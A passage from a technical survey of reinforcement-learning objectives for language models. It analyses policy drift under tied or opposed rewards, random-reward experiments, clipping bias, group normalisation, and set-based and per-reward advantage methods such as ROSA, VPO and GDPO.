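Most published evidence of this kind of drift comes from ties, in which several responses share the highest reward and at least one other response is worse. In one experiment in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO trains a small policy with three correct tokens. Even when the three start out equally likely, random differences in how often they are sampled eventually lead the policy to produce only one of them. Its total probability of giving a correct answer stays high throughout. Once a token is so rare that a group hardly ever contains it, it gets almost no updates and can't recover.

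*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves a similar result for any number of equally good responses and one bad one. Rad and colleagues and *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) both describe sampling noise in training with Wright–Fisher equations from population genetics, which model how the frequency of a gene can drift to 0% or 100% by chance. In Rad and colleagues' analysis of GRPO, the size of the fluctuations is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size, so a group of 64 has half the noise of a group of 16.

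A tie magnifies an imbalance in the policy, but exact opposition does not. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* distinguishes the first random step from what follows it. When the policy starts perfectly even, the average update doesn't favour any of the tied tokens. Once noise has made the policy uneven, the exact gradient can favour some of them, and training continues in that direction. When rewards are exactly opposed, the exact gradient is still zero after the policy changes, so the policy only follows a random walk. The collapse in these experiments is therefore probably faster and harder to reverse than drift under exact opposition.

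The closest measurement is from Rad and colleagues' programming experiment. In one condition, the checker passed half of the correct programs and half of the incorrect ones, so its verdicts carried no information. After 1,410 updates with groups of eight responses, the model solved 13.4% of the validation problems on the first attempt, compared with 12.8% before training. With a perfect checker, it solved 20.8%.

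The change of 0.6 points is small, as expected with a zero expected gradient, but it provides little evidence about drift. It is an average over five runs and 594 problems, so upward drift in some runs or problems would largely cancel downward drift in others.

### Language models trained on random rewards

Experiments with random rewards provide more evidence, because a random reward can be equivalent to two exactly opposed reward functions. Suppose two reward functions score every response 0 or 1 and always disagree, and one of them is chosen at random to score each response. Every response then earns 1 with probability one half. Rewarding each response by coin flip gives the same distribution, so the two setups are equivalent for training.

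In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained language models on coin flips and other uninformative rewards. One model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved greatly on MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable checkers, reports gains of 21.4 percentage points with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. The gains were much smaller on a newer test, AIME 2025, and models from the Llama and OLMo 2 families improved little or got worse.

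This seems to contradict the derivation, since under a random reward all policies have the same expected reward, so the expected gradient is zero. In 2025 Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to test training algorithms, since with them an algorithm that follows the true gradient should leave performance unchanged on average. They trained Qwen2.5 Math 7B models on the MATH dataset with four algorithms, using both random and correct rewards.

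Two of the algorithms, RLOO and REBEL, stay close to the true policy gradient. RLOO is REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline, the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. REBEL fits the reward differences between pairs of responses by regression, which approximates a natural policy gradient. Both improved the model with correct rewards and left its performance flat with random ones. PPO and GRPO could considerably improve or worsen performance with random rewards. GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another.

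Oertell and colleagues also trained a policy without a language model to choose between two options that were equally good on average. The policy showed no preference when trained with REINFORCE, but with GRPO it favoured whichever option was more likely at the start. This consistent preference means that the average update is no longer zero, whereas ordinary drift could explain an improvement with one seed and a decline with another.

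### How clipping creates a bias

Oertell and colleagues attribute the changes to shortcuts such as clipping and normalisation. But with coin-flip rewards, normalisation can't bias the first update on a batch. The rewards are independent of the responses, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that the normalised advantages are symmetric around zero, so upward and downward pushes balance for every response.

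PPO and GRPO can take several gradient steps on the same batch, and they clip updates based on the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. With the common limit of 0.2, clipping removes a token's contribution to the update if its advantage is positive and its ratio is above 1.2, or if its advantage is negative and its ratio is below 0.8. When advantages are random, this leaves only downward pushes above 1.2 and only upward pushes below 0.8.

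A token whose old probability was above 0.83 can never reach a ratio of 1.2, because its probability would have to exceed 1. It can therefore receive the one-sided upward pushes but not the one-sided downward ones. A token that starts at 0.02 can receive both, since it reaches the upper limit at a probability of only 0.024. This biases training towards tokens that were already very likely.

Rad and colleagues calculate that clipping affects training only through terms proportional to η² or smaller, as long as the steps are small. Normally the reward's contribution, which is proportional to η, is much larger. When the rewards cancel, that contribution disappears, and even a small bias can determine how the policy changes.

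Strengthening a model's habits can raise its score if the model already tends to solve problems well. *Spurious Rewards* gives this explanation for the results of its random-reward experiments. Qwen2.5-Math models often write solutions in the style of Python code, and they tend to be more accurate when they do. Training on meaningless rewards made them write this way more often.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) accepts that clipping favours likely tokens but argues that the habit this reinforces is recalling memorised answers. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Random rewards did not meaningfully improve performance on newly generated arithmetic problems, which the Qwen model can't have seen.

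### A dispute about clipping

Chen, Li and colleagues reject clipping as the cause of the accuracy gains. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on coin-flip rewards with groups of 16 responses and no KL penalty (a penalty for moving away from the starting model). Clipping was active for at most 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy on MATH-500 often rose in the runs without clipping and sometimes fell in the runs with it, which is hard to explain if clipping produces the gains.

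They also calculate that, with their settings, the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than it looks because it compares absolute sizes. With random rewards, the ordinary part points in a random direction each time and largely averages out, while a much smaller bias adds up if it always points the same way.

Clipping did change how varied the policy's outputs were, as measured by entropy. Entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. For a policy with two responses and no clipping, Chen, Li and colleagues show that random rewards reduce entropy on average when the probability of one response is between 0.176 and 0.824, and increase it outside that range. This means a fairly even policy tends to become more lopsided, and a very lopsided one slightly less so. The random walk described above gives the same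 thresholds.

Their other results are consistent with noise largely driving the policy. When they trained the same Qwen model on harder competition problems, its accuracy followed a path that "resembles a random walk" over 20 passes through the data. A stronger model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of unclipped training, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and its performance dropped sharply.

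To explain why stronger models gain more, Chen, Li and colleagues compare the advantage correct responses get from a perfect checker with what they get from a coin flip. If n of the G responses in a group are correct, the perfect checker gives them a total advantage of n(G − n)/G before division by the standard deviation. The expected loss from switching to a coin flip is the same amount, so correct responses lose their whole advantage on average. The variance of the loss is a quarter of that amount, which explains why accuracy fluctuates less when most responses are correct, but not why it should rise.

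Some of the reported gains may also reflect a low starting score, since a model can gain many points just by learning to present its answers in the format the checker expects. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claim of better reasoning should at least require the trained model to beat the original model when the original is given a few worked examples in its prompt, which takes no extra training.

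*Checking the Checkers* concludes that the question is still open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. None of the proposed explanations involves learning from the rewards, which contain no information about the answers. So if a developer's raters are exactly opposed, a rising benchmark score doesn't show that the policy has learned what any of them want.

### Group normalisation and narrow majorities

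When the system averages exactly opposed reward functions before updating, every advantage is zero, so clipping has no effect. Group normalisation doesn't change this, but it has a large effect if the rewards are even slightly out of balance.

When 51% of the reward functions favor one response and 49% favor the other, the averaged rewards are 0.02 and −0.02. In a group with equal numbers of each response, dividing by the group's standard deviation turns these into advantages of 1 and −1, the same as if every reward function agreed. With large groups and a learning rate of 0.1, the probability of the majority's preferred response then rises from 0.5 to 0.99 in about 200 updates, compared with 27,000 without the division.

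The same would happen in the parity task if R₁ had a weight of 0.51. Most of the untrained model's answers are mixed. Suppose a group of 16 contains one answer that matches the prompt's parity, one with the opposite parity and 14 mixed ones. Their averaged rewards are 0.02, −0.02 and 0 respectively, and normalisation turns the first two into advantages of about 2.8 and −2.8. The policy would quickly learn to satisfy R₁ and ignore R₂.

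Normalisation can hide a near-cancellation. Suppose a developer recruits a fixed panel of 11 people from an evenly split population. The closest possible split is six against five, which gives averaged rewards of about 0.09 and −0.09. Normalisation scales these up to 1 and −1, and the policy learns the preference of whichever side happens to have six members. The training curve looks the same as it would if the panel had agreed on everything.

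### Pulling towards the starting model or towards randomness

When the averaged reward is flat, the best policy under a KL penalty is the reference model, which is usually the model from before reinforcement learning. Rad and colleagues show that when the checker is uninformative, the reference model is the only equilibrium and the policy returns to it from either side.

The penalty also limits drift. In the two-response example it adds an average change of

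−ηβ p(1 − p)(d − d₀)

to the logit gap at each update, where β is the strength of the penalty and d₀ is the reference model's gap. This works like a spring attached to the random walk. With η and β both equal to 0.1 and a reference that gives the responses equal probability, p usually stays between about 0.3 and 0.7. If β is less than a quarter of η, the spring is too weak, and the policy is more likely to be found to one side of the reference than close to it. Neither Rad and colleagues nor Chen, Li and colleagues used a KL penalty in their experiments with uninformative rewards, so nothing of this kind held their models in place.

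A policy that stays near the reference can still favor one side. If the original model gives blunt feedback 80% of the time, the KL penalty preserves that proportion even when users are evenly divided. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* reaches a related conclusion that when responses are equally good, a KL penalty can preserve the initial diversity but cannot increase it.

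An entropy bonus instead pulls the policy towards equal probabilities. When the rewards cancel and there are only two responses, the policy settles at an even split, which looks like a solution. With a 51% majority, however, it settles at about 60% for the majority's response if the bonus has a strength of 0.1, and at about 98% if the strength is 0.01. If the developer also normalises the averaged rewards, the advantages become too large for a bonus of 0.1 to balance, and the policy produces the majority's response almost every time.

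The even split between two responses is also a special case, because there is no third response that satisfies neither reward function. In the parity task, 15 out of every 16 possible answers mix odd and even numbers, and the averaged reward scores them the same as the rest. An entropy bonus would push the policy towards choosing uniformly among all 3.2 million answers. The answers favoured by each reward function would then appear 1/32 of the time, about as often as before training.

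## Scoring several responses under each reward function separately

The signal in the parity task disappears because training averages the two rewards for each response before it compares responses with one another. ROSA, the objective that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, makes the comparison first. In its main version, ROSA+Max, the policy draws n independent responses to a prompt. For each reward function, the set score is the highest reward that any of the n responses earns, and the objective is the average of these scores over ρ:

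J = E_{Y₁,…,Yₙ∼π} E_{R∼ρ}[max(R(Y₁), …, R(Yₙ))].

With n = 1, this is the ordinary expected reward. With larger sets, r̄ can't replace the separate reward functions, because a maximum is not linear. For example, a set might contain two responses, one worth +1 under the first function and −1 under the second, and the other worth the reverse. Both have an averaged reward of 0, but the highest reward in the set is 1 under each function, so the set scores 1.

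Drawing several responses can favor a random policy over a deterministic one only if there is a distribution over reward functions. With a single function, no policy does better than one that always produces the best response. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (Nishimori and Parmas, 2026) shows that, in this case, scoring the best of several draws keeps a policy random for longer during training because gradients shrink near the optimum, but the best policy is still deterministic.

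### The gradient

We can derive the gradient by treating the whole set as a single response whose reward is the set score. The responses are sampled independently, so the log-probability of the set is the sum of their log-probabilities, and REINFORCE multiplies each response's ∇log π by the set score. By itself, this gives every response the same credit, even if only one of them succeeded.

A baseline fixes that. For response i, GX-Chen and colleagues subtract the score the set would have without it. This is a valid baseline because it doesn't depend on response i. If reward function R_k has weight α_k, the advantage is

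A_i = Σ_k α_k (max_j R_k(Y_j) − max_{j≠i} R_k(Y_j)).

Each bracket measures how much the set's best reward under R_k would fall without response i. It is positive only when response i is the single best response under R_k, and zero otherwise. No response gets a negative advantage, but the others still lose probability when the best response gains it.

### One update on the parity task

Suppose one of 16 answers matches the parity of the prompt's last integer and the other 15 mix odd and even numbers. Under R₁, the highest reward in the set is 1 with the matching answer and 0 without it, so the matching answer's advantage is 1. Under R₂, the matching answer earns −1 and the mixed answers earn 0, so the highest reward is 0 with or without it and its advantage is 0. The two advantages average 0.5. Vanilla policy gradient would give the matching answer +1 and −1, which cancel. The −1 has no effect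 in ROSA+Max because another answer in the set does better under R₂.

The table gives the advantages for this set and some others.

| Set of 16 answers | Answers with a nonzero advantage | Under R₁ | Under R₂ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 matching, 15 mixed | The matching one | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 matching, 14 mixed | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 matching, 1 opposite, 14 mixed | The matching one | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
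| | The opposite one | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 15 matching, 1 mixed | The mixed one | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 15 matching, 1 opposite | The opposite one | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 matching | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two matching answers each get 0, because removing either one leaves the maximum unchanged. So a set can contain good answers and still produce no update. A policy that has collapsed onto one type of answer also gets no update until it samples another type. The update then strongly reinforces the rare answer, which works against the drift that exactly opposed rewards otherwise allow.

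### The best policy under exact opposition

Let p be the probability of a matching answer and q the probability of an opposite one, with the rest mixed. Under R₁, the highest reward is 1 unless none of the n answers match, and it is −1 only if all of them are opposite. Its expected value is therefore 1 − (1−p)ⁿ − qⁿ. The expression for R₂ swaps p and q, and the average of the two is

J = 1 − ½[(1−p)ⁿ + qⁿ + (1−q)ⁿ + pⁿ].

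This expression is 0 for a policy that always gives matching answers, always gives opposite answers, or always mixes. It is 1 − 2^(1−n) for an even split between matching and opposite answers, which is 0.5 for n = 2 and 0.99997 for n = 16. A policy that guesses uniformly, like the untrained model, scores about 0.40 with n = 16. With n = 1, the expression is 0 for every p and q, which is reward cancellation.

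GX-Chen and colleagues prove their theorems for one-hot rewards, where each reward function gives 1 to a single response, different for each function, and 0 to everything else. The theorems don't cover the parity functions, which also give −1 and each accept many answers, but a short argument gives the same result. The bracket is g(p) + g(q), where g(x) = xⁿ + (1−x)ⁿ. For n of 2 or more, g is lowest only at x = ½. Since p and q add up to 1, both can be ½, so the even split is the only optimum.

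### Theorems for one-hot rewards

With m equally weighted one-hot functions, GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the only optimal policy gives each of the m rewarded responses probability 1/m, for any n of at least 2. If p_i is the probability of the response that function i rewards, a set contains it with probability 1 − (1−p_i)ⁿ, so

J = (1/m) Σ_i [1 − (1−p_i)ⁿ].

The derivative with respect to p_i is (n/m)(1−p_i)^(n−1), which falls as p_i grows for n > 1. Moving some probability from a more likely response to a less likely one therefore raises J, until all the p_i are equal. With n = 1 the derivative is the same for every p_i, so vanilla policy gradient does not favor any of the tied responses.

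A second theorem extends the result to set scores other than the maximum. When rewards are 0 or 1, a set score that ignores the order of the responses depends only on the number of successes, S. If the score always rises with S, but by less for each additional success, the uniform policy is again optimal. The derivative for p_i is proportional to the expected gain from adding one success to those among the other n − 1 draws. A higher p_i makes successes in those draws more likely, which lowers the expected gain from another. The mean does not meet the condition because every success adds the same amount.

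The Softmax score, for example, meets the condition. It averages the rewards, weighting each by its exponential, and equals eS/(eS + n − S) for S successes out of n. For n = 4, the score is 0, 0.48, 0.73, 0.89 and 1 for zero to four successes, while the maximum is 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1.

ROSA+Softmax can therefore learn from duplicates. In the parity set with one matching answer and 15 mixed ones, the matching answer gets an advantage of about 0.065. With two matching answers, each gets about 0.046, and the mixed answers get slightly negative values. ROSA+Max would give both matching answers an advantage of zero.

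### Unequal weights

When the reward functions have different weights, ROSA+Max favours the heavier ones without giving them everything. For one-hot functions in descending order of weight, the optimal probabilities are

p_i = 1 − (k−1) α_i^(−1/(n−1)) / Σ_{j≤k} α_j^(−1/(n−1)),

where k is the largest number of functions for which p_k is still positive. Responses beyond the first k get no probability. The formula comes from the same condition as before: among the responses the policy uses, α_i(1−p_i)^(n−1) must be equal.

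With two functions, it simplifies to p₁/p₂ = (α₁/α₂)^(1/(n−1)). Maximising the parity objective with unequal weights gives the same ratio and assigns no probability to mixed answers, so the table below also applies to exactly opposed functions.

| Responses per set, n | Majority's share of the policy, weights 0.75 and 0.25 | Majority's share, weights 0.51 and 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
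| 4 | 0.59 | 0.503 |
| 16 | 0.52 | 0.501 |

A 51% majority eventually takes over the whole policy under vanilla policy gradient, but gets between 50% and 51% of it under ROSA+Max. The weights matter less as the set size n grows, because a large set will probably include even a fairly unlikely response.

GX-Chen and colleagues describe the resulting diversity as calibrated to the reward distribution. With two functions and n = 2, the probabilities match the weights exactly, but with three or more functions a small set can leave out a minority. For weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the formula gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.33 and 0 at n = 2. At n = 4 they are 0.51, 0.38 and 0.11, and at n = 16 they are 0.37, 0.34 and 0.29, so a developer's choice of n also determines how much the weights count.

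### How many responses to draw

In the equal-weight theorem, n has no effect on where the optimum is, but it does affect how strongly training pulls the policy towards it. GX-Chen and colleagues measure this by the curvature of the objective at the optimum, which is

−(1/m) n(n−1)(1 − 1/m)^(n−2)

for each p_i. Their printed formula omits the factor 1/m, but this makes no difference to the choice of n. The curvature is strongest when n is near 2m and fades for much larger sets, so they recommend keeping n at 2 or more and below 2m.

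With two reward functions, that means two or three responses. The parity experiment used 16. At that size, a policy that gives 70% matching and 30% opposite answers scores 0.997, and an even split scores only 0.003 more. With n = 4, the same two policies score 0.75 and 0.875, so evening out the split raises the score more. The policy in the experiment still learned both types. Its pass rate of about 50% at k = 1 doesn't show how even the split was, because any policy that never mixes parities averages 50% across the two functions.

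The shortage of informative sets is part of the same problem. With n = 16 and a nearly even split, a given matching answer is the only one in its set about once in 33,000 draws, so ROSA+Max almost stops updating the policy.

### Comparison with entropy and diversity bonuses

Neither a multiplicative diversity bonus nor an entropy bonus solves the parity task. GX-Chen and colleagues also compare these methods with ROSA on the earlier tie example, where one reward function accepts only A, the other accepts only B, and neither accepts C. The table scores four policies. The entropy column adds the policy's entropy to its share of acceptable answers. The diversity column multiplies each acceptable answer's reward by the fraction of other draws that differ from it.

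| Policy | Acceptable answers | With entropy bonus | With diversity bonus | ROSA+Max, n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A or C equally | 50% | 1.19 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| A, B or C equally | 67% | 1.77 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| A or B equally | 100% | 1.69 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

A policy that is wrong half the time scores higher under both bonuses than one that is never wrong. A weaker entropy bonus would correct that ranking, but the highest-scoring policy would still produce C occasionally. A variant of the diversity bonus multiplies the set's average reward by its diversity. With very large sets, the highest-scoring policy under this variant produces C about 11% of the time.

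ROSA+Max has the right optimum here, but it doesn't always rank the other policies correctly. GX-Chen and colleagues object to methods that prefer a more varied policy with a lower average reward, and ROSA+Max does this too in the third row of the table, where it gives 0.80 to a policy that produces C a third of the time and 0.50 to one that always produces A. This ranking makes sense if someone who wants B will look at all four responses, since a policy that always produces A can never satisfy them, but it makes less sense if each person sees only one response.

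The methods also need different information. An entropy bonus needs only the policy, and a diversity bonus needs a measure of how different two responses are. ROSA needs the separate reward functions, so a developer who has stored only the average of the raters' scores can't use it.

### ReMax

In a contextual bandit, ROSA+Max has the same objective as ReMax, which appeared earlier in work on how an agent explores unfamiliar options. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) develops ReMax from a 2022 preprint. In ReMax, the distribution over rewards represents what the agent doesn't yet know about its environment.

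The paper's first example has two options, one worth 1 and the other 0, and the agent believes with probability 0.75 that the second option is the valuable one. With one try, the agent should always choose the second option, for an expected reward of 0.75. With two tries, the formula above gives a probability of 0.75 for choosing the second option on each try, and the better of the two tries earns 0.81 on average. With four tries, that probability falls to 0.59 and the average reward of the best try rises to 0.95.

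Another example from the same paper shows that scoring by the maximum can favour gambles. One option always gives a reward of 2. The other gives a larger reward α with probability 1/α and otherwise nothing, so its mean is always 1. With two tries, the best policy never chooses the gamble until α exceeds 2, then chooses it more often as α grows, reaching about 31% at α = 10. A policy trained with an entropy bonus would choose the gamble equally often for every α, because its mean doesn't change.

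In a game, an agent usually can't return to a position to try another move. Nishimori and colleagues therefore learn an estimate of each action's later rewards and treat the changes in that estimate during training as the uncertainty. They added this to PPO and allowed fractional numbers of tries. On four simplified Atari games, 1.2 to 1.4 tries worked best and beat PPO with an entropy bonus. On Craftax, a long survival game, the method reached 11.87% of the maximum reward, compared with 11.66% for PPO with an entropy bonus and 9.31% without one.

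These tests involve exploration, not opposed preferences. In the Atari-style games, the trained agent doesn't use its diversity at evaluation because it always takes its most probable action.

### Vector Policy Optimization

*Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) covers rewards with several parts, such as one score for each test a program has to pass. Its method, VPO, draws weights for the parts uniformly at random, takes the best weighted total among a set of candidates, and averages that total over the draws. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this is ROSA+Max with a particular ρ, in which each set of weights defines a reward function.

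VPO instead has the model write three answers one after another in a single output, so the second answer can depend on the first. This could help when the rewards are exactly opposed, because two independent draws from an even split are the same type half the time, whereas a model that conditions on its first answer can make the second the other type. GX-Chen and colleagues list three drawbacks: the model must follow a strict output format, large sets require very long outputs, and all the answers in a sequence share one advantage.

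VPO's random weights also avoid full cancellation. Suppose the two parts of the reward are a score and its negative. A set with both types of answer has an expected score of ½, compared with 0 for a set with only one type. The expected score is ½ rather than 1 because most random weightings mix the two parts, which partly cancels them.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested partial conflicts on four tasks, with Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In Maze, the model plans a route that collects items and avoids lava, and no route can satisfy every part of the reward. Answering MuSiQue and EUREQA questions requires several linked facts, and ToolRL tests calls to external tools. The table gives the best score among 30 candidates, scored with the fixed reward weights used in GRPO training.

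| Task | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with random weights | Best-of-k training, fixed weights | VPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.714 | 0.432 | 0.432 | 0.577 | 0.593 |
| MuSiQue | 0.423 | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.802 | 0.832 |
| EUREQA | 0.153 | 0.236 | 0.237 | 0.237 | 0.279 |
| ToolRL | 0.123 | 0.925 | 0.907 | 0.954 | 0.952 |

Random weights alone made almost no difference on three of the tasks, as the derivation for averaged rewards predicts. Best-of-k training, which uses a set score but fixed weights, produced most of the gain on Maze and MuSiQue. On EUREQA, much of the gain came from writing several answers in sequence, since a model trained that way with fixed weights reached 0.267.

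On Maze, the untrained model beats every trained model with 30 attempts, but with three attempts it scores only 0.341, compared with VPO's 0.512. A high score with many attempts therefore doesn't mean a model will do well with few. GRPO scores 0.432 with either three or 30 attempts because its answers are nearly identical.

VPO also needs the parts of the reward to disagree. On UltraFeedback, a dataset for training chat models, five reward scores rose and fell almost together, and VPO did no better than training on a single score.

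### ROSA's tests on partial conflicts

GX-Chen and colleagues ran three further experiments with ROSA, none of them on exactly opposed rewards. The first used the six reward curves on which vanilla policy gradient neglected the minority, with weights from 0.3 down to 0.1. The policy takes a number between 0 and 10 as input and outputs one of 128 values between 0 and 4. With eight responses per set, ROSA+Max covered all six curves, roughly in proportion to their weights. Vanilla policy gradient covered more of the curves with a strong entropy bonus than with a weak one, but it also put probability on values that no reward function favoured.

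The formula for unequal weights fits this result fairly well. Where the curves are far enough apart to count as separate responses, it predicts probabilities of about 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20 for the three functions with the largest weights and 0.12 for each of the others.

The second experiment used the four length preferences. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a small instruction-tuned language model, on 7,500 problems from MATH for 10,000 steps, with eight responses per problem. On MATH-500, the ROSA policies gave correct answers in all four length ranges, while vanilla policy gradient gave them mainly in one. The length preferences that averaging cancels therefore affected the policy without reducing its accuracy.

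The sample answers to one problem, which asks for the value of (1 + 2i)6 − 3i, are less impressive. The short answer solves it in 196 characters. The long one uses 4,245 and repeats the same two steps several times between general remarks about complex numbers. The reward functions measured only correctness and length, so training did not reward a longer answer for explaining more.

In the third experiment, which used the panels of eight judges, ROSA was more robust to the mistaken judges than vanilla policy gradient and two methods that give low scores when judges disagree. It also had a higher pass@k on AIME 2025, which contains harder competition problems that the models had not trained on. GX-Chen and colleagues plot these results without giving the values, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

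Spreading probability over the judges' answers can reduce accuracy when one answer is right. Suppose three judges reward the correct answer and the other five each reward a different wrong one. The correct answer has the highest averaged reward, so for a single problem the best policy under vanilla policy gradient always gives it. ROSA+Max with eight responses would give it only 27% of the time. But if the other five judges all rewarded the same wrong answer, ROSA+Max would still sometimes give the correct one, while the best policy for the averaged reward would always give the wrong one.

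### Who benefits when each user sees one response?

Under exact opposition, every policy has an averaged reward of zero, including the one that ROSA trains. The parity objective rises from 0 to almost 1 only if the policy produces several responses and someone picks the right one. A user who reads only one answer still gets the wrong type half the time. A policy that always gave matching answers would fail just as often overall, but its failures would all fall on the same half of the users, whereas the even split spreads them among all users.

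Researchers who developed related methods largely accept this. Nishimori and colleagues start by observing that an agent with only one try should choose what it believes is best. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues write that VPO "trades pass@1 for pass@k" and is for systems that search through many candidates. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, GRPO did better than VPO with one attempt, but VPO overtook it when both had more attempts.

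If a developer uses the averaged reward to choose among 16 responses, they all score zero and the choice is arbitrary. The selection has to come from the user or from a scoring rule that reflects what that user wants. If each answer is equally likely to be one the user likes or one they dislike, three independent answers give them an 87.5% chance of seeing at least one they like.

When reward functions only partly conflict, ROSA can make individual responses worse. Suppose one rater gives response A +1 and response B −1, a second rater does the reverse, and both give 0.4 to a compromise, C. Vanilla policy gradient learns to produce C every time. With n = 2, the best policy for ROSA+Max produces C 40% of the time and A and B 30% each. With n = 16, C drops to about 3%, and the average reward of a single response falls from 0.4 under vanilla policy gradient to about 0.01. Whether that is an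 improvement depends on whether users will see several responses to choose from.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that diversity is the rational choice when the developer doesn't know the true reward. A prompt often leaves out what the user wants, a reward model may be wrong, and committing to one kind of answer makes either mistake permanent. They also want to keep the policy flexible so that later fine-tuning can adapt it to an individual. In scientific work such as drug discovery, a system can generate many candidates and keep the few that succeed.

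The argument from later fine-tuning is the most relevant to opposed preferences, because it doesn't require the first user to choose among several answers. Later training can reinforce either blunt or encouraging feedback if the policy still produces both, but it must first rediscover a style the policy has lost. GX-Chen and colleagues measure the range of answers the policy can produce, but they don't test this kind of adaptation. The VPO results support the case for search and selection more directly.

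### The cost of scoring

With m reward functions and n responses, each prompt needs n × m rewards. The parity task needs 32, and eight judges scoring eight responses would need 64. When the functions are simple rules, computing the rewards takes little time. For example, the four length preferences only require checking each answer for correctness and counting its characters once. If each reward comes from a person or a large language model, scoring may take more time or compute than generating the responses.

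Vanilla policy gradient on an exactly averaged reward needs as many scores as ROSA, and both methods can reduce that number by sampling reward functions from ρ. ROSA's gradient estimate stays correct on average with one randomly sampled reward function per prompt, which requires only n scores. That function must score the whole set, because if a different one scores each response, the highest score no longer measures how well the set does under any one of them.

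## Computing a separate advantage for each reward

ROSA keeps reward functions separate by scoring a whole set of responses under each one. A simpler approach is to compute an advantage for each reward, add up each response's advantages, and update the policy as in GRPO. This takes no more scoring than GRPO on a summed reward. Three methods from 2026 work this way. GDPO normalises every reward within the group before adding, GD²PO also discards responses whose advantages disagree, and GPDPO recovers some information from the responses that GD²PO discards. Their developers designed them for rewards that only partly conflict, such as accuracy and brevity.

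### Normalising each reward before adding

GDPO applies group normalisation to each reward i separately to get an advantage A_i, then takes the weighted sum Σ w_i A_i as the response's total advantage. Finally, it rescales these totals across the whole batch of prompts so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

Liu and colleagues use an example with two responses to one question and two rewards, each 0 or 1, to illustrate what GRPO loses. The table gives the advantages before the batch step.

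| Total rewards of the two responses | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| Equal totals | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Unlike GRPO, GDPO gives more weight to a lead of two rewards than to a lead of one. Leaving out GRPO's division would have the same effect, but when Liu and colleagues tried this on tool calling, the model never learned the required output format.

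The last row can hide a conflict. Two responses may tie because one earns only the first reward and the other earns only the second, and then GDPO's advantages cancel just as GRPO's do. Liu and colleagues overlook this in an example with three responses. The first reward is 1, 1, 0 and the second is 0, 0, 1, so every total is 1 and GRPO's advantages are all zero. They write that GDPO "would yield non-zero advantages". The advantages for each reward are non-zero, but the second reward's are the negatives of the first's, so they sum to zero for all three responses.

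Normalising each reward separately changes how much each one counts. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed the same step without the batch rescaling. It shows that GRPO on a summed reward tends to optimise whichever reward varies most within the group. In one test, Llama-3.2-3B was trained to translate English into Japanese with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. GRPO raised the readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, but accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and one output was a simpler English sentence instead of a Japanese translation. MO-GRPO ended at 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. An automatic judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for GRPO's.

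If two rewards have the same spread within a group, normalising them separately only rescales their sum. Ichihara and colleagues also give a formula for the correlation between the summed advantage and each reward. For two rewards it reduces to √((1 + c)/2), where c is the correlation between the rewards themselves. This gives 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 0.22 at c = −0.9. The value falls towards zero as c approaches −1, so the update reflects each reward less as the conflict between them grows.

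Liu and colleagues tested GDPO against GRPO on tool calling, mathematics and programming. For tool calling, they trained Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples with the format and correctness rewards described earlier. Averaged over five runs, accuracy on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 40.9% and 39.2% for the 3-billion-parameter model.

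The mathematics test has two rewards that conflict more, one for a correct answer and one for a length of at most 4,000 tokens. Under both methods, the model learned within about 100 steps to keep its answers short, and its accuracy dropped during that time. The table gives results on AIME competition problems.

| Model | Measure | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
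| | Over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Over the length limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO loses less accuracy than GRPO, but the Qwen model's accuracy still falls by almost seven points as its answers get shorter. On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, halving the weight of the length reward made little difference. Giving the length reward only to short answers that were also correct worked better, because the policy could no longer gain that reward by giving up correctness. With this change, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, while the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

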